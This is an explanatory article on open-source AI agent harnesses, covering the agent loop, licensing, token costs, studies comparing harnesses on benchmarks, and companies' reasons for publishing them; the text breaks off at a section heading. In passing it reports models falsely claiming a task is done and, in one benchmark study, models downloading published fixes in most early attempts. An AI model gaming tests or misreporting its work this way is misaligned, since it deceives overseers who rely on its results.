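# Open-source agent harnesses and the spread of autonomous agent tools, 2025 to 2026

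## Models, agents, harnesses and open licences

A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, takes in text (often images and sound as well) and produces text. An agent harness is an ordinary program around the model that can open files, run commands and search the web in response to the model's output. Together they make an agent, a system that can take a series of actions towards a goal. Agents were first widely used in programming, where they write, test and repair code. In 2025 and 2026, several of the companies that build models, and many independent developers, published their harnesses as open source, so anyone may read, change and build on the code.

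The standard formula, agent = model + harness, comes from *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness* by Trivedy (2026), an engineer at LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents. Trivedy counts all code and configuration other than the model as part of the harness. The harness lets the model remember earlier conversations, run code, look up recent facts and set up a computer for a job, none of which it can do on its own.

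### One request, step by step

Suppose the owner of a bakery keeps her website as a folder of files on her laptop, and the site gives the wrong opening time for Sundays. She could describe the problem to a chatbot. The model would produce advice about which line to look for, and she would then have to find the line and change it herself. (Strictly, even a chat window is a very small harness, as Trivedy points out, because some program has to keep the earlier messages and send them to the model again.)

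With an agent, she types that Sunday opening should be 10, not 9. The harness sends her sentence to the model along with a list of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request for the harness to carry out, in this case to search the folder for the word "Sunday". The harness runs the search and sends the result to the model, which replies with a second tool call, this time to edit one line of the contact page. The harness makes the change, perhaps after asking her to approve it, and reports back to the model. The model then produces a sentence telling her that the page now gives the right time. The model only produced text throughout, and the harness turned some of that text into actions on the laptop.

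Providers measure and price this traffic in tokens, units of text that are often shorter than a word. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at one time. The bakery's five pages fit easily, but the harness would have to select what to send from something as large as a newspaper's archive. The harness also stores the conversation, because the model keeps nothing between replies.

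In *My AI Adoption Journey* (2026), the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto writes that an agent must at least be able to read files, execute programs and make requests over the internet. Harnesses range from that minimum to very large products. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven of them. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has a core of about 100 lines, while OpenAI's Codex has about 1.1 million lines.

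A user can often change the model and keep the harness, or change the harness and keep the model. Grootendorst (2026), in *A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses*, imagines the same model inside four open harnesses and describes four quite different agents. Pi has very few features, while OpenClaw connects to more than 30 chat channels and can start itself on a schedule. Grootendorst suggests that the harness may shape the output as much as the model does, or more. This judgement comes from reading code, not from measurement, but it is a good reason to ask which model and which harness any claim about "an agent" concerns.

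### What a harness is not

A framework, such as one of LangChain's libraries, is code that a developer imports to build an agent. A harness, such as Codex CLI, is already built, so the user only has to install it and type. *What is an agent harness?*, a post from Arize, which sells tools for evaluating agents, objects sharply to calling LangChain's LangGraph library a harness, because a framework depends on a human designer to put the parts together correctly. Barbaste and colleagues make the same distinction but think it is fading. Some harnesses now come as libraries that other programs can import, and LangChain has released a finished harness. Even so, Barbaste and colleagues found no harness that ran on a general-purpose framework across roughly four million lines of code.

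An evaluation harness tests an agent, which is a model plus the agent harness that lets it act. It is part of a benchmark, a standard test for AI systems. SWE-bench, for example, consists of real problem reports from software projects, and its evaluation harness gives each one to an agent and checks the repair. For the bakery, the equivalent would be a program that gives an agent a hundred faulty websites and counts how many it fixes.

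An orchestrator divides work among several harnesses. The data company Databricks published one, Omnigent, in June 2026. According to Barbaste and colleagues, it can direct eleven harnesses from different makers, including Claude Code and Codex, and has no editing loop of its own.

### Where "harness engineering" comes from

Programmers have long used "harness" for the equipment that runs software tests. "Harness engineering" is much newer. Hashimoto used it on 5 February 2026 for the habit of responding to each mistake an agent makes by changing its written instructions or building it a tool, so that it does not repeat the mistake. Hashimoto added that there might already be an accepted term for this.

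Six days later OpenAI used the phrase in a headline. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes a small team that built an internal product of about a million lines in five months and had agents write all of the code. The article's body uses "harness" only once, in "evaluation harnesses", which is again the testing sense. Böckeler (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, noticed this and guessed that the title was an afterthought inspired by Hashimoto.

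Sources disagree about who coined the term. Osmani, in *Agent Harness Engineering*, credits Trivedy. Barbaste and colleagues put Hashimoto first and credit Trivedy with defining it, and Böckeler's remark on 17 February that the term was two weeks old is consistent with that order. The meaning has also shifted. Hashimoto meant what a user adds around an agent that already works, such as instructions and test scripts for one project. Trivedy's definition covers the whole program around the model, and agent makers now use the word in much the same way. For example, an OpenAI engineer whom Willison (2026) quotes divides Codex into a model, a harness and the "surfaces" through which people reach them.

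### What a permissive licence allows

Copyright normally prevents people from copying or altering someone else's program. An open-source licence is the owner's standing permission to do both. Most well-known open harnesses use one of two permissive licences, MIT or Apache 2.0.

The MIT licence, which fits on half a page, gives anyone free permission to use, copy, change, publish and sell the software, provided they keep the copyright notice and licence text with it. The longer Apache 2.0 licence grants much the same freedoms. It also licenses any patents that contributors hold on their contributions, requires people who change files to mark them as changed, and withholds the right to use the owner's trademarks. Both licences exclude any warranty, so users have no warranty to rely on if a faulty harness deletes their files.

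Unlike "copyleft" licences such as the GPL, neither licence requires anyone to publish their changes. A company can alter an open harness and sell it as part of a product while keeping the changes secret. Competitors can also build on the harness, as Alibaba did when it adapted Google's Gemini CLI into Qwen Code for its own models.

Unlike the makers of open-source harnesses, the AI company Anthropic reserves all rights in its harness, Claude Code. The programmer Willison (2025) pointed out this difference on the day OpenAI released the open-source Codex CLI, which otherwise looked to him like OpenAI's version of Claude Code. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* allows another company to preinstall Claude Code in a product, but that company must leave the program unmodified and may not resell the model use that goes with it. Each end user must sign in with their own account or key.

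A program can have a public code page, and outsiders can even read its source, without it being open source. Anthropic has a public page for Claude Code on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, but Anthropic's *Claude Code* page refers readers to the company's commercial terms. Copies of Claude Code's source circulated from March 2026. OpenClaude (2026), a project with code derived from Claude Code, acknowledges that the original remains proprietary and offers only its contributors' modifications under MIT terms, "where legally permissible".

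### An open harness, an open-weight model and a free service

Open-source agents are usually not free to run. OpenAI publishes Codex CLI under Apache 2.0, but recommends that users sign in with a ChatGPT plan. It also describes using an API key, a code that charges use to an account. Either way, the licence covers the harness, while the model is hosted, meaning that it runs on OpenAI's computers and OpenAI decides who may use it and at what price. Similarly, Amplifying's *DeepSeek Harness* (2026) lists the harness from the Chinese company DeepSeek as free software, with a charge for model use.

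An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numbers set during training) anyone can download. With enough hardware, a person can run it at home without paying a provider. Grootendorst's teaching harness, TinyAgent, uses about 600 lines of Python to turn a copy of Google's Gemma 4 running on the user's own machine into an agent. No company can cut off this agent by closing an account. The user still pays for the computer and electricity, and the model's licence is separate from the harness's.

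A free service may have no open code. Barbaste and colleagues list Amp, a coding agent with a closed harness and a free tier funded by advertising. Its users have no right to modify the program, and the company can withdraw the free tier. A company can also end a service whose code is open, as Google did in June 2026 when it ended Gemini CLI's service for consumers, although the code is under Apache 2.0.

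If a person misuses an open harness with a hosted model, the model's provider may be able to detect the misuse and close the account. There is no provider to do this when the same harness, under the same licence, runs an open-weight model on the person's own computer.

### Releases from 2022 to 2026

Researchers built agents for some years before companies sold them widely. The main steps were these:

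- **October 2022:** Researchers publish ReAct, a method in which a model alternates reasoning with actions; all eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied use some version of it.
- **August 2023:** Microsoft researchers publish AutoGen, a framework for agents that converse with one another.
- **Spring 2024:** A Princeton group releases SWE-agent, which gives a model special tools for viewing and editing code.
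- **February 2025:** Anthropic introduces Claude Code, a closed harness, as the Chinese technology outlet recounts in 钛媒体's *亲历者讲述：Claude Code是怎样炼成的？*
- **16 April 2025:** OpenAI releases Codex CLI under Apache 2.0, its first significant open-source tool since 2019 according to Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI debuts new ‘reasoning’ models and coding agent*.
- **June 2025:** Google releases Gemini CLI, also under Apache 2.0.
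- **November 2025:** Peter Steinberger starts OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people reach through their messaging apps, as a weekend project.
- **13 August 2026:** DeepSeek releases version 0.1 of DeepSeek Harness, under the MIT licence as TechNode's *Against Claude Cowork, DeepSeek opens its open-source Harness to developers* (2026) reports.

DeepSeek's harness is still a preview for developers. Every part of it, including the model and the main loop, is a plugin that others can replace. OpenClaw has attracted much more attention. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* gives it about 388,000 stars by late August 2026 and calls it the fastest-growing project in the site's history. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure attention rather than use.

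Open release is common but far from universal. Barbaste and colleagues examined harnesses from four model companies. OpenAI, Google and Mistral developed theirs in the open, and Anthropic did not. GitHub's Copilot CLI and xAI's Grok Build are also closed.

Over the same two years, models improved and the number of users grew, so it is easy to credit or blame open licences for changes that better models or more users caused. This makes three questions harder to answer. Why do companies that sell access to models give away the software that makes those models useful? Why did people adopt agents so quickly, and in programming before most other work? What goes wrong when almost anyone can run a capable agent, and how much of it would happen if every harness were closed?

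## How a harness turns a model into an agent

The search and the edit in the bakery example were two passes through a cycle that programmers call the agent loop. On each pass, the harness sends the model the whole record of the job so far.

### Fixing a failing test

Suppose the bakery's website now has an order form, with a short program that works out the price. Orders of twelve or more rolls get 10% off. The owner also has a test, a second program that feeds the first a known order and checks the answer: twelve rolls at 50p each should cost £5.40. The test fails, so she types "The price test is failing. Fix it." In outline, the harness then does this:

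```
history = standing instructions + list of tools + project notes + request

repeat:
    if history is nearly as long as the context window:
        history = a shorter version of history
    reply = call the model with history
    add reply to history
    if reply contains no tool call:
        show reply to the user and stop
    for each tool call in reply:
        if the rules allow it, or the user approves it:
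            result = run the tool call
        else:
            result = "permission refused"
        add result to history
    if the job has reached a limit on steps, time or money:
        stop
```

The first line builds the prompt, which is all the text the model receives in one call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex does this. Codex puts general instructions and tool descriptions first, followed by the folders in which the agent may write, the rules on when to ask for permission, any notes the user has saved for the project, and the name of the current folder. The owner's seven words come last.

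The model's first reply is a tool call, which names a tool (here the command line) and gives the command to run (here the test). A well-designed harness checks that the call is complete before running it. Pi, for example, runs none of the tool calls in a reply that hit the length limit, because a truncated command can still look valid.

Next the harness checks whether it may run the command. Chen (2026), in *Unlocking the Codex harness*, shows the prompt a Codex user sees before the agent can run the tests. The user can allow the command, allow every command that begins the same way, or refuse. The loop waits until the user chooses.

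The owner picks yes. The harness runs the test, adds the output ("expected 5.40, got 6.00") to the history and calls the model again. The model's second reply contains a tool call to read the pricing program. The third contains one to change "more than 12" to "12 or more", and the fourth contains one to run the test again, which now passes. The fifth reply contains no tool call, only a sentence explaining that the discount now starts at twelve rolls. The harness shows her the sentence and stops.

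In most harnesses, a reply without a tool call is the only sign that the work is finished, so the loop also ends when the model wrongly reports success. Barbaste and colleagues found a few harnesses that guard against this. Hermes rejects the final answer if the model has changed code without checking the change, and makes the model continue. Aider checks the code after each edit and sends any errors back to the model, up to three times by default.

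An agent can also fail to stop. Gemini CLI ends the loop after five identical tool calls in a row, and OpenCode asks the user what to do after three. Pi has no such check and no limit on the number of steps.

### What a long task costs

The model retains nothing between calls, so Codex and most other harnesses resend the whole history every time. This hardly matters for the bakery's five calls, but in a job of fifty calls it accounts for most of the cost.

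Let the starting prompt be *c* tokens long, and let each step add *d* tokens (the model's tool call plus its result). The first call sends *c* tokens, the second *c* + *d*, the third *c* + 2*d*, and so on. Over *n* calls the total input is:

*nc* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2

An agent that starts with a 10,000-token prompt and adds 2,000 tokens per step sends 108,000 tokens in its 50th call. All 50 calls together send 2.95 million tokens, of which 500,000 come from resending the starting prompt and 2.45 million from resending the accumulated steps. Because the second part of the total grows roughly with the square of the number of calls, doubling the job to 100 calls raises the total to 10.9 million tokens, about 3.7 times as many.

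Providers reduce this cost with prompt caching. They store the results of processing a prompt and reuse them when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. This works well in an agent loop because each prompt is the previous one with new text added at the end. Vaughan (2026), in *Prompt Caching in Codex CLI*, puts the saving on cached input at up to 90%.

In the example, only 108,000 tokens are new, with 10,000 in the first call and 2,000 in each of the other 49. The remaining 2,842,000 are repeats, and at a tenth of the price they cost as much as 284,200 new ones. The total cost therefore equals that of about 392,000 full-price tokens. This excludes the model's output, which providers charge for separately, and the fee some charge for putting text into the cache.

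The discount for cached text varies widely between providers. Liu and Han (2026) report in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that the maker of GLM-5.3-Flash charges 28.7% of the full price for cached text, while DeepSeek charges 3.3% for its V4-Flash model. At those rates, the same 50 calls would cost as much as 924,000 full-price tokens with GLM-5.3-Flash and 202,000 with V4-Flash.

Caching also fails if anything near the start of the prompt changes. According to Bolin, this happens in Codex when the user changes the model or the available tools during a job. An early version of Codex lost the discount by accident because it listed the same tools in a different order from one call to the next. In the example, one miss at the 25th call would add about 50,000 full-price tokens, or an eighth of the bill. Codex avoids such misses by leaving old text unchanged. If the user moves to another folder, for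 instance, it adds a note at the end of the history instead of correcting the folder name at the start.

The context window sets a second limit, since a long enough job will fill it. Most harnesses then use compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter version. Seven of the eleven that Barbaste and colleagues examined have a model write a summary once the history passes a set length. A summary can leave out something the agent later needs, such as a condition in the original request. Hermes keeps the full text of the earlier conversation in a searchable database, so the agent can look up what the summary omits.

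The size of the starting prompt depends on the harness. Liu and Han measured the fixed part, which contains instructions and tool descriptions, at 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in Mini-SWE-Agent. Mini-SWE-Agent still used the most tokens of the three when running DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It took an average of 141 steps per task, compared with Claude Code's 104, and the extra steps outweighed its shorter prompt, as the square in the formula would suggest.

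### Seven parts of a harness

Barbaste and colleagues divide a harness into seven subsystems, including the loop. They chose eleven harnesses that differ widely in size and purpose, and read each as it stood in July 2026. Four come from model companies: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe. The other seven are OpenHands, Aider, Mini-SWE-Agent, Hermes, Pi, OpenCode and OpenClaw. The table shows the smallest and largest forms of each subsystem that they found.

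| Subsystem | What it does | Smallest form | Largest form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | Alternates model calls with actions, and stops | Mini-SWE-Agent: a plain loop with one tool | OpenHands: a permanent log of every event, from which a user can replay or branch a job |
| Model connection | Builds the prompt and sends it to a provider | Mini-SWE-Agent: one call and one template | Hermes: five separate connection methods and profiles for 29 providers |
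| Tools | Carry out actions, above all editing files | Mini-SWE-Agent: the command line only | Claude Code: 43 tools, some of which it describes to the model only when needed |
| Memory and context | Fits the history into the context window and keeps facts for later jobs | Mini-SWE-Agent: the full history, however long | Codex: a background agent that collects lessons from past sessions |
| Safety and permissions | Allows, refuses or asks about each action | Mini-SWE-Agent: limits on cost and steps | Codex: written rules, a model that reviews requests, and a sandbox on three operating systems |
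| Orchestration | Starts further agents and divides work among them | Aider: none | Claude Code: agents that start agents of their own |
| Extensibility | Lets users add abilities | Mini-SWE-Agent: programmers can swap in their own parts | Pi: almost every feature is an add-on |

The fix to the pricing program would use the first five. Orchestration matters for larger jobs, where one agent might search the code while another runs tests. Extensibility covers skills, which are packaged instructions for a particular kind of work, and connections to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard. Nine of the eleven harnesses accept skills and eight support MCP.

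The study describes how the harnesses work but does not test how well they perform. Its account of Claude Code is older than the rest because it relies on the source code that circulated in March.

None of the eleven programs was built on a general-purpose framework; every team had written its own loop. This surprised Barbaste and colleagues, who had expected at least some of the open-source projects to use LangChain or a rival. They checked each program's list of required libraries, searched the code for more than a dozen frameworks, and spent several weeks looking for exceptions. The closest they found were Aider, which can install a framework to answer questions about its own manual, and OpenCode, which uses an outside library to communicate with models.

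Barbaste and colleagues think the teams wanted code they could easily inspect, because errors in an agent that edits real programs can have serious consequences. That is plausible, but the code alone cannot show why the teams made this choice. The sample also leaves out LangChain's own harness, Deep Agents, which does run on a framework, so the finding applies only to the eleven harnesses studied.

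The harnesses also use simple methods to search a project. To find the bakery's discount rule, an agent searches the files for a word such as "discount", much as a programmer would. None of the eleven harnesses searches code with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage, though many AI products search documents that way.

None of the harnesses' standing instructions tell the model to refuse harmful requests. The developers leave this to the model's training and its provider. Deleting all the instructions from an open harness therefore removes no such rule.

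Eight of the harnesses had already appeared in the study's April edition, so the researchers could compare them across three months. Competitors had copied one another freely. Codex had adopted Claude Code's names for the points where users can insert their own commands, and OpenHands could read Claude Code's add-ons. Some developers had also relaxed their rules. Mistral Vibe's instructions had forbidden the model to commit changes (record them permanently in a project's history), but by July they included directions for doing so.

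### How much the harness affects the score

In OpenAI's *Codex as a platform*, Bonamy and Choi (2026) report that two harness features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The two features were compaction and retained reasoning, which carries the model's hidden working over from one call to the next.

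OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* says that the company already used both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, and that the gain applies to the public set of games. The model had scored 7.8% with the official harness.

This was a company's test of its own product, but the benchmark's organisers later found a similar effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, scored 62.7% on non-public games with the standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. That run cost $26,000. With a harness that retained its reasoning and used compaction, the model scored 99.9% for $19,000.

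A gap of this size can reverse a ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol beat the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored only in OpenAI's own set-up, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, told the site that using different settings for different providers raises "a potential parity issue", but he found this acceptable as long as everyone reports the settings and the cost.

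Another figure has weaker support. *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026* (Zaninotto, 2026) opens with a test in which one model succeeded on 68% to 88% of the same 25 tasks, depending on which of eight harnesses it ran in. Zaninotto calls this "about the only thing anyone has properly measured" but credits it only to "someone", with a link to Composio, a company that sells the tool connections used in the test.

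*8 Best AI Agent Harnesses in 2026* (Dash, 2026) describes a test in which Composio ran the Chinese model Kimi K3 in each harness on office work, such as updating spreadsheets, checking calendars and reconciling invoices. Oh My Pi came first with 22 tasks and Codex last with 17. The test did not cover programming, although Zaninotto's survey is about coding agents.

Each harness had one scored attempt at each task, so luck could explain much of the gap. Oh My Pi failed only the three tasks that every harness failed, so it passed every task Codex passed, plus five more. If the two were equally good and differed on five tasks, all five would favour the same harness about one time in 16. Comparing the best and worst of eight harnesses makes a gap like this even more likely to arise by chance. Dash lists the single attempt among the test's limitations.

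One task was to count new subscriptions across ten quarters of records. Kimi Code stopped after five tool calls and found 222 of the 354. The four harnesses that got it right made between 14 and 27 calls. But making more calls did not help in general. Over the whole test, Grok Build made 402 calls and Pi made 223, and both passed 18 tasks.

Liu and Han designed their study to separate the harness's effect on scores from chance. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and Mini-SWE-Agent on real software faults from SWE-bench Verified, then repeated many of the runs unchanged to measure how much scores vary on their own. They also cut off the agents' internet access, because in early trials DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the published fix in 71% of their attempts.

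On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered 13% of outcomes, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Changing the model altered 26%. Each harness ranked first with some models but not others. On a larger set of 445 tasks, the average scores of Claude Code and Mini-SWE-Agent across four models differed by only 0.2 percentage points.

Some combinations of model and harness did differ. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses, apparently because it does not ask the model to continue when a reply hits the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat Mini-SWE-Agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. Someone who tested OpenCode with only one of these models would draw the wrong conclusion about how it performs with the other.

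Costs varied more than scores between harnesses. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, but the number of tasks solved did not detectably differ. With Claude Opus 5.5, costs were nearly the same in all three harnesses.

Other researchers report much larger effects on scores. *How good is your harness?* statistically separates the effects of the harness and the model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and finds that choosing the best harness helps about as much as choosing the best model. Zhang, Wang, Hamm and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite a leaderboard on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in another. Greyling, in *Agent = Model + Harness*, reports that six harnesses running the same models scored between 52.4 and 76.2 on Harness-Bench.

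Part of this disagreement comes from how researchers connect a harness to a benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. Few of the earlier comparisons included repeat runs, though scores from ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified can differ by up to 6 points. One company advertises that its harness beats Claude Code by 2.4 points, which is well within that range.

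The rest may come from which harnesses a study compares. The standard ARC-AGI-3 harness did not keep the model's reasoning between calls, though the games require a player to build on what it has learned. Restoring something the model needs can raise its score a great deal. Claude Code, OpenCode and Mini-SWE-Agent all supply what most programming tasks require, so switching between them has less effect. The research institute imec similarly found that three coding harnesses, run with their default settings, each solved between 44% and 53% of the tasks.

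For coding with a strong model, the choice among established harnesses probably matters less than the choice of model. But on long, unfamiliar tasks, a poor harness can keep a model from showing most of what it can do.

### What a hundred lines can do

Researchers at Princeton and Stanford built Mini-SWE-Agent and kept it small to see how much the model could achieve with little help. Its only tool is the command line. The model reads the bakery's pricing program by requesting a command that prints the file, and changes it by requesting a command that replaces one piece of text with another. Each command starts afresh, so moving to another folder in one command has no effect on the next. The harness adds every result to the history, which it never shortens.

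The hundred lines are only the core of the program, which Barbaste and colleagues put at around 5,000 lines in total, and it relies on an outside library to reach the models. It still does about as well on SWE-bench Verified as harnesses many times its size. In tests by Liu and Han, it solved 37 of the 45 hardest tasks with Claude Opus 5.5, while Claude Code solved 36 or 37, depending on the run.

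Another experiment in the same study suggests why so little code is enough. In separate runs, Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, removed its command line, and used a year-old version. Each time, the number of tasks Claude Opus 5 solved differed from its usual number by at most one, evidently because the model could reach the same result in another way.

A small harness is at a disadvantage on long jobs. With Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of Mini-SWE-Agent's 45 attempts at the hard tasks ended because the history outgrew the context window. The two harnesses that use compaction each lost at most one attempt for this reason. Most of the 11 attempts were at tasks that the other harnesses also failed, so few of them would have succeeded with compaction.

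The extra code in larger harnesses mostly serves other purposes. Barbaste and colleagues found that about three-fifths of OpenCode's code is for the interfaces that people and other software use, including terminal, web and desktop versions. Codex has more than 100,000 lines of code for features such as add-ons, voice and links to other applications. Large harnesses also let people resume an interrupted job, undo an agent's changes or block a dangerous command. Grootendorst shows that Hermes and OpenClaw also store information about the user for their work as personal assistants.

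Benchmark scores reflect almost none of this, but anyone who leaves an agent alone with their files has good reason to want it. The basic loop, by contrast, is easy to reproduce. Barbaste and colleagues print a working 90-line harness for readers to copy, so a company could not stop others from building agents by keeping its own harness secret.

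## Why developers publish their harnesses

OpenAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek have all published harnesses, even though this gives their competitors working code. Many independent programmers have published theirs too. Some developers have explained their reasons in interviews and blog posts. Outsiders have inferred other reasons from what companies published and what they kept back, but this is weaker evidence because one release can fit several motives.

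### Free harnesses and paid models

Two products are complements if people use them together, so when butter gets cheaper, people buy more bread. The programmer Joel Spolsky used this idea in *Strategy Letter V* (2002) to explain why large companies paid their staff to write software that anyone could get for free. He argued that those companies sold a complement to the software. IBM, for example, sold consulting, and clients would buy more of it when the software cost less.

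A harness and a hosted model are close complements, since neither can do an agent's work alone. In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002), the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole say that for a company to publish its code, the extra profit on the complement must exceed what it could have earned by selling the code. Suppose a company has 100 customers and makes a monthly profit of $10 from selling each one the harness and $20 from their model use, or $3,000 in total. If it gives the harness away, it needs 150 customers to make the same profit. If the free harness also runs other companies' models, and a third of users choose one of those, it needs 225 users.

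On the podcast Dev Interrupted in early 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the engineers on OpenAI's Codex, gave several reasons for open-sourcing it. One was that OpenAI wanted to show how well its models could perform with a simple harness around them, which comes close to this motive. The rest of the case for the motive is inference. The newsletter rickhigh describes the arrangement as "The loop is open. The behavior that scores is metered." The dated history in *Agent IDE* (2025), a public copy of the Codex code, shows that OpenAI added a ChatGPT sign-in on 16 May 2025, a month after release. This also fits the motive, because it tied the free program to the company's existing accounts.

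Free harnesses can increase spending on models. Hiner (2026), in *OpenAI's secret weapon underneath Codex*, recalls that some developers ran up bills of $20,000 a month early in 2026, when OpenClaw and other agents first became popular. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenClaw's creator on joining OpenAI and what's next* that Rene Haas, the head of the chip designer Arm, expects a large rise in token use per person and named OpenClaw as a driving force behind it. OpenClaw's creator sold no model, so model companies gained from a complementary product they had not paid for.

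The argument is weaker if a user can take the free harness and pay someone else for the model. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) explains that Codex permits this because it reaches models through Open Responses, a published interface that other providers can also offer. OpenAI has some protection, though, because it trains models specifically for Codex. Sottiaux told the podcast Software Engineering Daily (2026) that GPT-5-Codex, a variant of GPT-5, gets better results in the Codex harness than GPT-5 does. The host, Kevin Ball, had found that in Cursor, a rival coding tool, the ordinary GPT-5.1 often worked better for him than the Codex version. Another provider's model may be at a similar disadvantage in Codex.

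A company can also give a harness away without making it open source. In spring 2025 Claude Code had no subscription of its own, and users paid Anthropic for tokens. Cat Wu, Claude Code's product manager, said on the podcast Latent Space that this came to around $6 a day for each active user. Wanting to sell a model can therefore explain why a harness costs nothing, but not why its licence lets people alter the code.

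### When OpenAI opened Codex

Open Source For You's *OpenAI Open Sources Codex Harness Framework* (2026) reported that OpenAI opened the harness on 20 August 2026, but OpenAI had done so sixteen months earlier.

OpenAI's first commit to the repository (the project's public folder of code), on 16 April 2025, included the licence file. *Agent IDE* preserves that commit, and the file was still unchanged in August 2025. Willison noted the licence on the day of release. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, recorded it as Apache 2.0 on 12 May 2025, when Codex already had 22,063 stars and 2,186 forks (copies that others can develop separately). In March 2026, five months before the supposed opening, an OpenAI engineer told an interviewer where to find the sandbox in the public code.

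The mistake probably comes from a post OpenAI published on 14 August 2026, in which Bonamy and Choi invite developers to build on "the open agent harness". They list the parts that OpenAI publishes and explain how to use them. A reader who knew Codex only as a finished product could easily take the post for the release itself.

The error matters to the question of OpenAI's motive. OpenAI opened Codex when the product was new and had few users to lose, two months after Anthropic introduced Claude Code. If it had opened Codex in August 2026, it would have been giving away a mature product with millions of users.

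### Codex inside other companies' products

The August post describes a change of emphasis. Bonamy and Choi present Codex as a component for other companies' software and offer three ways to connect it. A script can run one job and collect the result. An application can start and resume jobs through a code library. A company can also build its product around the "app-server", a program that keeps conversations open, reports each step and passes on requests for approval.

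Their example is Relay, a sample program for a fictional shipping company. An employee selects a late shipment and clicks a button to compare ways to recover it. Relay supplies the shipment's details, and Codex fetches current data and sets out the options. Codex can rebook the shipment only after a person approves. Codex would run the agent loop, and the shipping company would own the screen, the records and the rules.

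GitHub and JetBrains have built Codex into programming tools, and Cisco uses it in a product for managing networks and other infrastructure. Thrive Holdings and Crete tried it on tax returns. Bonamy and Choi report that the pilot handled 7,000 returns and cut preparation time by about a third.

Publishing the harness can make money for OpenAI because, in the words of the post, "model access and managed services remain separate". Preparing each tax return uses a model, and OpenAI can charge for that use without having to learn how tax offices work. How much it earns depends on how many of these companies stay with OpenAI's models, since the licence allows them to connect others.

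Sottiaux gave a version of this motive as one reason for the original release. OpenAI expected a lot of tinkering with agents, and an open core would let people make things it had not imagined. He told Dev Interrupted that he hears every week from another company built around the open agent, including one that adapted it to edit spreadsheets and another that put it into a browser. These small companies are better evidence for the motive than GitHub or Cisco, because a large company can negotiate a contract to use closed code, as customers who preinstall Claude Code must do on Anthropic's terms. A start-up can begin building on Codex immediately, without asking permission.

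### Code that users can check

An agent runs commands on its user's computer, so the user has reason to want to know what limits it. Michael Bolin, who leads the open-source side of Codex, described those limits in Turing Post's *What is harness engineering?*. On a Mac, Codex uses Seatbelt, the operating system's own sandbox, so the public code shows only how Codex calls it. On Linux, Codex combines three existing tools. For Windows, OpenAI wrote its own sandbox and published the code.

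Anyone can also read the standing instructions that Codex sends to the model. Ed Bayes, a designer on the team, told Software Engineering Daily about a tweet announcing that someone had "leaked" a new model's instructions, which were already in the public repository.

Bolin limited his claims about how much a reader can learn from the code. The harness restricts which folders a command can touch, but the model chooses which commands to request, and most of what the industry calls safety depends on that choice. Someone who copies Codex and keeps OpenAI's model gets both protections. Bolin said the protection that depends on the model is "a little more up in the air" with another company's model.

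Sottiaux's first reason for the release was also to show how agents work, though more to programmers than to worried users. He said that there was "a lot of mysticism" about agents at the time and that OpenAI wanted people to see how simple one could be.

Users do not seem to insist on being able to inspect the code, since Claude Code won a very large following with closed code. Inspection also doesn't require an open licence. One of the hosts of Latent Space suggested to the Claude Code team that they could let people read the source without granting the right to reuse it, which would satisfy many of those asking. If trust were a company's only motive, it could do this and give up fewer rights than it would under an open licence.

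### Help from outsiders

Open projects can attract free labour. Willison noted in February 2026 that OpenClaw had 10,000 commits from 600 contributors less than three months after its first commit. Few start-ups could hire that many programmers so quickly.

OpenAI's experience was mixed. Sottiaux said that the Codex team at first accepted too many contributions and "lost control over the repo". The team then decided to rewrite the program from TypeScript into Rust, because it expected millions of agents to run at once and wanted efficient code. Volunteers had written their improvements for the TypeScript version, and Sottiaux called the change "a bit of a difficult moment with the community".

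Bug reports have been more useful to the team than contributed code. Users often identify the faulty line and suggest a fix. According to InfoQ, the team learned some of its methods for managing long histories and prompt caching from these reports. The team also gets ideas from the forks. OpenAI's engineers work with the developers of some forks to bring changes back into the main version, and several of the heaviest users inside OpenAI keep their own forks.

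Agents have probably made volunteers' code less valuable to a project. Sottiaux remarked that writing code now takes so little effort that the bottleneck has moved to reviewing it. A stranger can produce a large contribution in minutes, but someone on the team still has to decide whether to trust it. Another of Sottiaux's reasons for opening Codex was that agents would change how open-source projects work, and the team wanted to learn how by running one.

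### Shared formats

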